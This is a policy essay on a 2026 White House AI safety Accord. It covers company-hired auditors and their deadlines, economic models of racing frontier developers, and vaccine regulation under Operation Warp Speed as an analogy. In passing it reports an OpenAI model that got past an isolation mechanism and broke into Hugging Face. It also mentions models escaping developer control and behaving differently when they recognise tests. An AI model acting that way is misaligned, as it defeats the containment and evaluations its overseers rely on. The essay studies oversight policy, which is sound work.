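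The Accord has four layers. The first layer is internal controls, which track what a company's models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, check whether the models behave as intended, and block them from launching cyberattacks. An internal team makes sure the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator verifies this. An independent board committee reads the auditor's reports and oversees repairs.

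Three of the Accord's four layers check a company's internal controls. The Accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold back a model. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as designed without judging whether the design is good enough.

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the Accord nonbinding. The signers face no penalty for breaking it. According to Basu, the text leaves room for binding rules later. Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

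It had no dates at first. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
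| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Target date for independent directors to meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to apply, which each company writes for itself.

Another problem is that, as Deutscher notes, the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, so the outside auditors and board committees are probably the main gain. Recent failures suggest that both could be useful. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, which is the kind of weakness an auditor could find. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders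 had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models broke into other organisations' computers. A board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously if they had reached it.

The promises have some indirect force. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) also announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors commonly weigh such programmes when deciding whether to charge a company and how much to fine it, so a developer under investigation would look worse if it had skipped an audit or ignored the auditor. But missing an Accord deadline isn't a crime, so this matters only once prosecutors suspect the developer of one.

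Companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the task force. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic before the government punished the company.

### Why a racing developer won't wait a month

The Accord does not limit the speed of frontier AI development. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out the consequences in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

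Gan models three equal developers during a "takeoff", which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that beats the best human experts in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. When the developers race, capability research takes half of their compute, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of a catastrophe during it is 75 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose them by judgment.

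Danger comes from keeping a capable model in use, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the 5 percent rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower developer therefore reaches each stage knowing more but spends longer there. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of knowing more outweighs the risk of the added time. If developers learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

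Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the risk from each month. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. A developer will accept another month of delay only if waiting cuts the hazard by enough, and for a racing developer "enough" has three parts:

- Discounting adds 0.25 percent a month, because money that arrives later is worth less. An industry acting as one company would count only this.
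- Shared hazard adds 0.50 percent. If one developer of three waits a month, danger falls by only a third as much as if all three wait, but that developer still loses a full month. It therefore wants three times the reduction, 0.75 percent instead of 0.25.
- The prize adds 7.5 percent. The winner gets commercial leadership, which Gan assumes is worth as much as the three businesses put together. A one-month head start raises a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35.0 percent, which makes its expected payoff 2.5 percent larger. Multiplying by three, for the same reason as before, gives 7.5.

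The total is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times what an industry under a common rule would require. Under such a rule, a company still wins the prize, but hurrying doesn't improve any company's odds.

### Racing against a common rule

Gan's common rule sets one capability research share for every developer, at the level that is best for the three of them together. These are the results, along with some variations:

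| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
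| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Speed matters half as much to the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

All of these are scenario numbers and not forecasts, as Gan states.

The 69-month figure calls for particular caution because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Over 69 months, it grows about 2,900-fold. Companies would have to keep buying chips at that pace for almost six years while using a tiny fraction of them to build better models, and few investors would pay for that. A government could more plausibly try the version that caps the delay at one year, which leaves the risk at 47 percent.

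The prize matters more than the shared hazard in this scenario, though how much more depends on which one Gan removes first. Without the prize, risk falls to 12 percent. If the prize stays but each developer counts the full hazard of its own research, risk falls to 33 percent. On average across the two orders, the prize explains about 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule.

### What the other levers do in this model

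In Gan's model, adding a developer makes everyone race harder, because each one has another rival to take the prize from. Risk rises from 53 percent with two developers to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These results assume that splitting the industry does not by itself make it more dangerous. If each new developer brings its own danger, the incentive to race stops growing beyond three developers, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated. The result counts against subsidies that create new frontier developers. It applies less to city compute vouchers, because the model treats all developers as equals and most voucher recipients are far from the frontier.

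More surprisingly, making speed matter less also lowers risk. In the baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If each month's lead has half the effect, that figure falls to about 1.6 and risk falls to 49 percent. A government can make speed matter less by splitting its contracts among suppliers and letting latecomers bid, while long exclusive deals make it matter more. But federal contracts are small compared with the commercial market, so rules that help ordinary customers switch between models would probably do more.

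Direct support for safety helps less than it first seems to. Gan raises every developer's safety share and lets them choose their speed again:

| Safety share of compute | Capability research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety compute cuts the risk only to 53.6 percent, partly because developers go faster when it is safer to do so. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, Gan's formulas would give a risk of about 46 percent, so the speed-up cancels roughly a quarter of the risk reduction. Most of the remaining risk would exist even without the speed-up, because extra safety compute has diminishing returns and 18 months is a short time to learn.

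Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If each month of it yields 25 percent more knowledge, risk at unchanged speed falls from 75 to 63 percent. But racing developers then raise their capability research to 61 percent of compute, and the risk ends at 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, the developers' response cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. This is the risk compensation that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe. It reduces the benefit of public computers for safety researchers or shared test sets, but at least about two-thirds of the benefit remains.

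In theory, openness has the strongest effect. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance the whole industry's frontier. In the model, developers then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. Gan writes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals read the releases too. The ideal case also leaves out people who might misuse what the companies publish.

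### How much to believe

Gan inferred the effect of the prize rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, then chose the contest strength that would produce that share. The 7.5 percent is what discounting and shared hazard do not explain, so it would also include the effect of any other reason developers are fast.

One such reason is that they may think the danger is small. The developers in Gan's model would put at least half of their compute into capability research even with no prize when the catastrophe risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. He cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If company leaders believe something similar, weakening the prize would slow them less than the table suggests.

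This also suggests a use for auditors that the model leaves out, because its developers all know the true risk. An auditor who finds a flaw the company had missed may persuade its leaders that the danger is greater than they thought. A month's delay cuts the hazard of racing developers by only 1.7 percent when the full-speed risk is 25 percent, but by 8.3 percent when it is 75 percent, so a more worried company has more reason to wait.

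The model also assumes that each developer picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so nobody reacts to a rival's breakthrough. The payoff excludes customer revenue, which is why some of the racing developers end up serving no customers. A real company needs that revenue and would probably speed up less. The model also omits foreign rivals and any danger after the takeoff ends. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed 50 percent.

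Gan's model fixes safety effort and lets developers choose their speed over time. The compute price model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager lets developers choose their safety effort, but its race lasts a single period. In both models, developers use part of any safety improvement to increase performance, and this agreement makes that result more credible than any of the percentages.

### One developer slowing alone

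Anthropic's six-week training delay of November 2026 is the best recent example of a company holding back on its own, though the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

Gan asked what happens if one of his three developers slows for the whole takeoff while the other two respond as they like:

| The careful developer's capability research share | Rivals' share | Risk | Risk if all three adopted the careful share |
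|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A company that restrains itself alone achieves between 27 and 30 percent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every company. Its rivals also slow a little in these cases, but only when the prize is large compared with the rest of their business. When the prize is smaller, they respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

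Anthropic did much less than any developer in this table. If its delay put it six weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals, then by Gan's formulas its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to about 31.1 percent, and the industry's risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 percent. If the true delay is two or three days, the risk falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the reduction in Anthropic's chance of winning shrinks in the same proportion.

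The model's key variable is the share of compute that goes to capability research, and a company can postpone one big training run without reducing that share. Judging a voluntary delay therefore requires knowing how the company used the chips freed by the delay. An auditor under the Accord could check this if the company asked, but none of the four layers requires the check.

There is still a case for one company slowing down alone. Amodei argues that rivals copy a careful leader, which the developers in Gan's model can't do because they care only about survival and money. A delay can also make a common rule easier to negotiate by showing that one company is willing to give something up. No one has yet quantified either benefit.

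### When competition pays for safety

Competition does not always work against safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs but occasionally gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to penalties. Both the agencies and the supplier can buy more data for safety training, which makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The data an agency buys suits its own business better, but the data the supplier buys helps every agency.

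Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits, because part of the reward for being safer comes from taking rivals' customers. Suppose two agencies sell similar products (substitutability γ = 0.8) that nobody would buy for more than a dollar, and each has costs of 40 cents per unit, including the cost of accidents. By his profit formula, if one agency's safety training lowers its costs to 35 cents, its profit rises by about 30 percent before the cost of the training, and its rival's falls by about 11 percent. If both do it, each gains only about 17 percent.

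The supplier, by contrast, may spend too little on safety training, because the training benefits every agency but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. This is worrying for frontier safety because the supplier is in the position of a frontier developer.

Audits and fines can correct this by enforcing a minimum level of safety. In the model, both the supplier and the agencies then invest more, but strict rules could cut profits enough to drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies avoid that risk at public expense. The Accord's minimum standards are weaker than the ones Tsoy studies because each company sets its own, so it can choose a level it already meets, and it faces no fine for falling short.

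Tsoy's results cover ordinary accidents, such as toxic answers and bad advice, and explicitly exclude catastrophic risks. He also assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. Within those limits, his findings fit with Gan's. In both models, companies compete by doing whatever wins customers. An agency that causes fewer accidents wins customers because it bears the cost of those accidents itself. The cost of a catastrophe falls mostly on people outside the company, and customers can't tell in advance which developer is more likely to cause one, so companies win customers through speed instead.

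Public funding could therefore concentrate on the supplier's share of safety work and on dangers that customers can't see. Businesses that use AI already have a commercial reason to prevent embarrassing chatbot mistakes, so public money spent on that would add little.

### Who pays the auditors

Each signer hires its own auditor. Normally the company also pays the fee, decides what the auditor may see, and chooses whether to renew the contract. An auditor who reports serious problems risks losing that client and perhaps others.

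The best evidence on company-paid audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system. Under the normal one, auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for airborne particles broke the legal limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliant, and the factories later polluted less.

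Audits of Anthropic or Google may be more reliable than those of Gujarat's factories, because AI auditors have reputations to protect beyond one local market and the companies would gain little from a report that nobody believes. But Gujarat's auditors misreported pollution even though it can be measured and compared with a legal limit. Whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgment, so an auditor who wants to please a client need not write anything false.

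Financial auditing offers a closer comparison. In 2000, the year before it collapsed in an accounting scandal, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Congress responded to the scandal in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under the act, companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors must hire and supervise them, the auditors may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting, and a separate public board inspects their work.

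The Accord partly provides one of these protections, since an independent board committee will review the auditors' reports. But the commitments do not require the committee to choose the auditor, and no body inspects the auditors. Gan points out that the companies also do not have to publish the results. The auditing standards could also come from the industry. Deutscher describes an existing framework that the start-up AIUC developed with advice from several prominent AI companies.

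Most of the Gujarat remedies would be cheap to copy. If each audit cost $10 million, an assumed figure, all six would cost $60 million a year, which Anthropic spends on compute in about 13 hours. The companies could pay that into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors, much like the clearinghouse the Federation of American Scientists has proposed. Government testers could repeat a sample of the work. If UK AISI's staff took only an afternoon to break a safeguard that an auditor had just approved, the auditor's other clients would have reason to doubt its work.

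Finding enough auditors will be harder. The AI safety field has roughly a thousand people, many of whom already work for the developers, and an auditor may hope to get a job at one later. Requiring auditors to wait a year or two before working for a client would help keep them independent but make them even harder to recruit.

The Accord probably raises frontier safety slightly, because it commits six companies to outside checks that some of them might not have arranged. It does nothing to slow the race between them. The evidence is weak, since the auditors have not reported yet and the estimates of the Accord's effect come from a model with assumed numbers.

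## Operation Warp Speed and the rules for vaccine approval

In 2020 the American government spent heavily on Operation Warp Speed, which paid drug companies to race for a COVID-19 vaccine, but a regulator that the companies could not pick still decided whether a vaccine was safe. The White House did hold up one part of the test for approval for weeks before an election. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, each AI developer picks its own auditor and writes its own standards.

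### Who paid for failure

A new vaccine has traditionally taken more than ten years to develop, according to the review *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. Part of the reason is financial risk, since a failed vaccine would leave its manufacturer with an idle factory. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* explains that manufacturers rarely expand production before they know that a vaccine works and that they are allowed to sell it.

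Warp Speed, which the health and defence departments launched in May 2020, moved much of that risk to taxpayers. Officials backed six candidates, two in each of three vaccine technologies, so a flaw in one technology would not end the programme. Companies began large-scale production while their trials were still running. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) puts federal obligations at about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and its *COVID-19* (2021) puts them at $20 billion or more by mid-March 2021. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* reports $29.2 billion in vaccine purchase orders.

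Each company got a first order for 100 million doses on its own terms:

| Company | Value of first order | Price per dose | When the government paid | Emergency clearance by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | $19.50 | On delivery, after clearance | December 11 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | $12.25 | At production milestones | December 18 |
| Janssen | $1 billion | $10 | At production milestones | February 27 |
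| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | $12 | At production milestones | None |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | $16 | At production milestones | None |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | $18 | At production milestones | None |

Pfizer took on the risk of developing its vaccine in exchange for a guaranteed buyer. The other five companies also took federal money for development, and their milestone payments did not depend on clearance. If one of their vaccines failed, the government could end the contract and pay for the work already done.

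The five companies that took development money also let federal officials into their factories and agreed that another manufacturer could make their vaccine if they abandoned it. Pfizer took no development money and accepted neither term, so the contract conditions applied only to the companies that wanted the subsidy, while the law on vaccine approval applied to all six.

### What the regulator still required

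The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a vaccine in the United States. In an emergency, it can authorize an unlicensed vaccine if the evidence suggests that it may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks. That is a weak standard for something that millions of healthy people will take. In *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the FDA therefore asked for clear evidence from at least one well-designed phase 3 trial, the large final stage of human testing.

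Fink (2020) told the regulator's outside advisers in *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* that a vaccine had to prevent at least 50 percent of cases compared with a placebo, and that the margin of error had to rule out efficacy below 30 percent. At least half of the volunteers needed two months of follow-up after their last dose, because serious reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks.

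The 50 percent floor mattered more because so many companies were racing. Fink warned that the risk of letting through a weak vaccine grows with the number of candidates in trials. If six weak vaccines each had a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass about 14 percent of the time. A weak vaccine could harm people by giving them false confidence, and regulators might later clear even weaker vaccines by comparing them with it.

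Roll Call reported that Pfizer expanded its trial from 30,000 to 44,000 people. If half of them got the vaccine, a side effect that affects one person in 7,000 would very probably have appeared at least once. Rarer effects show up only after release, so the FDA wanted companies to keep following their volunteers and to monitor the public. By January 2021, monitoring had found severe allergic reactions in about 11 of every million Pfizer doses. In April, health officials recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare blood clot, roughly one for every million doses given.

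Some requirements did loosen. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials, and at least half of them began human testing before finishing certain animal studies, relying partly on data from earlier vaccines of the same type. Emergency clearance required two months of follow-up, while a full licence is usually based on at least six. GAO concluded that development "generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations". It drew on company questionnaires and documents, and did not judge whether the vaccines met the legal standard.

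### The follow-up rule and the election

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3, 2020. Pfizer hoped for trial results in late October. Roll Call pointed out that only people who had enrolled by late July could have had two months of follow-up by then. The follow-up rule probably ended any chance of clearance before the election, according to CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*.

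The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reconstructed the dispute in 2022. Its Democratic majority was hostile to Trump, but its account rests on officials' messages and an interview with Stephen Hahn, then head of the FDA. The FDA had told companies about the two-month rule over the summer. When it submitted the formal guidance for approval in September, officials at the White House and the health department objected. On September 23 Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, reportedly told Hahn that the White House would not approve it. That evening Trump called the guidance "a political move". Hahn refused to change it, arguing that a change would become public and damage confidence in the vaccines.

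The FDA then published the rule another way. On October 6 it released *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), the briefing papers for its outside advisers' meeting on October 22, with the two-month requirement in an appendix. Hahn told the White House that the papers were coming but did not ask permission. Meadows called afterwards to say that the guidance now had approval. Trump complained on Twitter of "another political hit job", as AP's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022) recounts.

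The rule was FDA guidance, which is not legally binding, and Hahn had given in to pressure before. In August he overstated the benefit of a blood-plasma treatment at a press conference with the president, then apologised the next day. But companies had already planned their trials around the two-month requirement, and in September nine of them had publicly pledged to seek clearance only after phase 3 results showed their vaccines were safe and effective. The World Health Organization was proposing to ask for even more data. The advisers' meeting mattered most, because it gave the FDA a routine reason to publish the rule. In 1956, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission could ignore its safety panel partly because it could keep the panel's report secret.

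The White House pressed the FDA again in December. The agency's advisers reviewed Pfizer's vaccine on December 10, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA would clear it. The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines immediately, and the press reported that Meadows had told Hahn to clear Pfizer's vaccine that day or resign. Hahn recalled only an unfinished remark that might have concerned his job. The FDA issued the clearance that day. Because it had already decided to, the pressure could have sped up the clearance by hours at most.

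### What the wait cost

In hindsight, the two months of follow-up delayed vaccines that worked. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines each prevented about 95 percent of cases, and the follow-up found nothing that would have stopped either. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year, or 38,000 to 55,000 a day on average. A critic could fairly say that every day of extra caution led to more deaths.

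The actual loss from each day of waiting was smaller, because doses were scarce at first and factories kept running during the follow-up. Companies had doses ready to ship at clearance, which made up for part of the lost time. Paying for early production therefore reduced the delay caused by the safety test. Without early production, each week of testing would have set back the whole supply by about a week.

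Warp Speed still missed its production goal of 300 million doses. Companies had released about 64 million by the end of January 2021, though the first doses arrived in December, ahead of the programme's target.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that developing and delivering COVID-19 vaccines cost $79.4 billion worldwide and produced benefits worth between $6.4 trillion and $64 trillion, depending on how one values health. Even the low figure is about 80 times the cost. But they compare the vaccines with having none at all, while the value of a subsidy depends on how much sooner the vaccines came because of it. Pfizer finished first without American development money, though it had an advance order, so some vaccine would probably have arrived fairly soon anyway. The estimate also covers every country's spending, so it does not isolate the effect of Warp Speed.

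### Paying the runners-up

Warp Speed split its orders among several companies instead of giving them all to the first to finish. If two equally matched companies compete for $2 billion of orders and the first to finish gets everything, a shortcut that raises a company's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent is worth $200 million. If each company instead gets $1 billion once the regulator clears its vaccine, the shortcut earns nothing extra from these orders and could lead the regulator to reject the vaccine. In Gan's model of the AI race, the prize for coming first accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between racing and a common rule, so splitting the orders addresses the larger part of the problem.

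The programme still paid for speed. Moderna's contract added $3 a dose, or $300 million, if the FDA cleared its vaccine by January 31, 2021, and Moderna met the deadline six weeks early. A deadline bonus rewards a company for speed without requiring it to beat its competitors, and this one was due only if an independent regulator agreed that the vaccine was good enough.

Finishing last was still a disadvantage. Between December and February the government ordered another 200 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna, and both could sell abroad. A late company may also face a harder trial. Fink noted that once a licensed vaccine is widely available, researchers may have to test new ones against it instead of a placebo. The law also rules out emergency authorization when an adequate, approved and available alternative exists. The first COVID-19 vaccines were scarce and had only emergency authorization,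 so neither obstacle blocked Moderna or Janssen.

Insurance of this kind is expensive. AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi had $4.6 billion of the $8.75 billion in first orders, and none had been cleared for use in the United States by late March 2021. By then AstraZeneca had orders for 300 million doses, as many as Pfizer. The government might not have paid the full sum for doses it never received, but it had to accept that much of the spending would look wasted afterwards.

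### The Cutter incident

American regulators had learned the value of inspection from a polio vaccine disaster in 1955. Jonas Salk's vaccine contained virus that manufacturers killed with formaldehyde. Its trial was much larger than that of any COVID-19 vaccine, with injections for 1.8 million children, according to FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*. The trial's success became public on April 12, 1955. The government licensed the vaccine within a day under political pressure, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026).

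The trial had tested the vaccine, but officials did little testing of the batches that companies then sold. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) explains that the government laboratory released most batches after reading the manufacturers' records, and had finished its own cell-culture tests for live virus on only about half of them. The records covered only batches that a company wanted to sell, so officials never learned about the ones it had thrown away. Records of those batches would have shown that formaldehyde often failed to kill the virus on schedule.

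Several batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus. The first report of a paralysed child reached the Public Health Service on April 25, and the company began recalling its vaccine two days later. In early May the government recommended halting all polio vaccination until it had checked the manufacturers. In the first month the Public Health Service counted 69 polio cases among 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine, or 17 per 100,000, compared with fewer than 1 per 100,000 for the other manufacturers. Paralysis usually began in the injected limb. Dhawan and colleagues report that, in all, 164 people were severely paralysed and 10 died, including relatives and neighbours who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

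Haste was only part of the cause. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's history of the case, notes that the manufacturers did not fully understand the process for killing the virus. Before the trial, the Swedish virologist Sven Gard had presented evidence that Salk's method was unreliable, but Salk did not change it.

The reforms dealt mainly with inspection. The Public Health Service turned its minimum requirements into binding regulations, tightened the tests for live virus, inspected factories more often and set up a unit to track polio cases. It also created a separate Division of Biologics Standards with more staff and better facilities. The division moved to the FDA in 1972, and its successor evaluated the COVID-19 vaccines.

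A mistake tested the newer system in 2021, when workers at a Baltimore factory that made both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines mixed up ingredients and spoiled up to 15 million doses. Warp Speed had paid for early production there, but the factory needed separate FDA clearance and had not yet received it, so none of those doses reached the public.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Vaccine regulators had an established test that compared infections in two groups of volunteers, and they knew from decades of records how soon reactions usually appear. No such trial can measure the chance that a frontier model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

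The FDA could also block a vaccine, since no company could sell a dose without its permission. The American government's AI testing centre has no power to block a release. Without such a power, a government that tied its subsidies to approval would have to rely on the developer's own judgment or on an auditor the developer pays.

The Cutter vaccine did terrible but limited harm. About 400,000 people received it, the company could recall the rest, and the virus spread little beyond households. Nobody can recall an AI model once thieves or the public have copies, and a single dangerous model could act in many places at once.

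Vaccines and frontier models also differ in when they can cause harm. Stored vaccine doses harm no one, so the government could safely pay for production before the trials ended. A frontier model can do damage during testing or internal use, as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did, so paying developers to build models early would add to the danger that the test is supposed to catch. A government could more safely pay in advance for things that do no harm before they are needed, such as secure testing facilities.

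Finally, the government was the vaccine makers' main American customer. The companies also knew that frightened people would refuse a vaccine they distrusted, which gave the companies a commercial reason to want a strict regulator. AI developers sell mostly to businesses and consumers, who cannot see catastrophic risks. Warp Speed's first $20 billion would cover only about six months of Anthropic's compute.

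Subsidising several AI developers and making the money conditional on independent approval would probably raise frontier safety compared with a subsidy alone. There is strong evidence that Warp Speed combined speed with a working safety test, but only weak evidence that the same approach would work for AI, which has neither such a test nor a regulator that can refuse approval.
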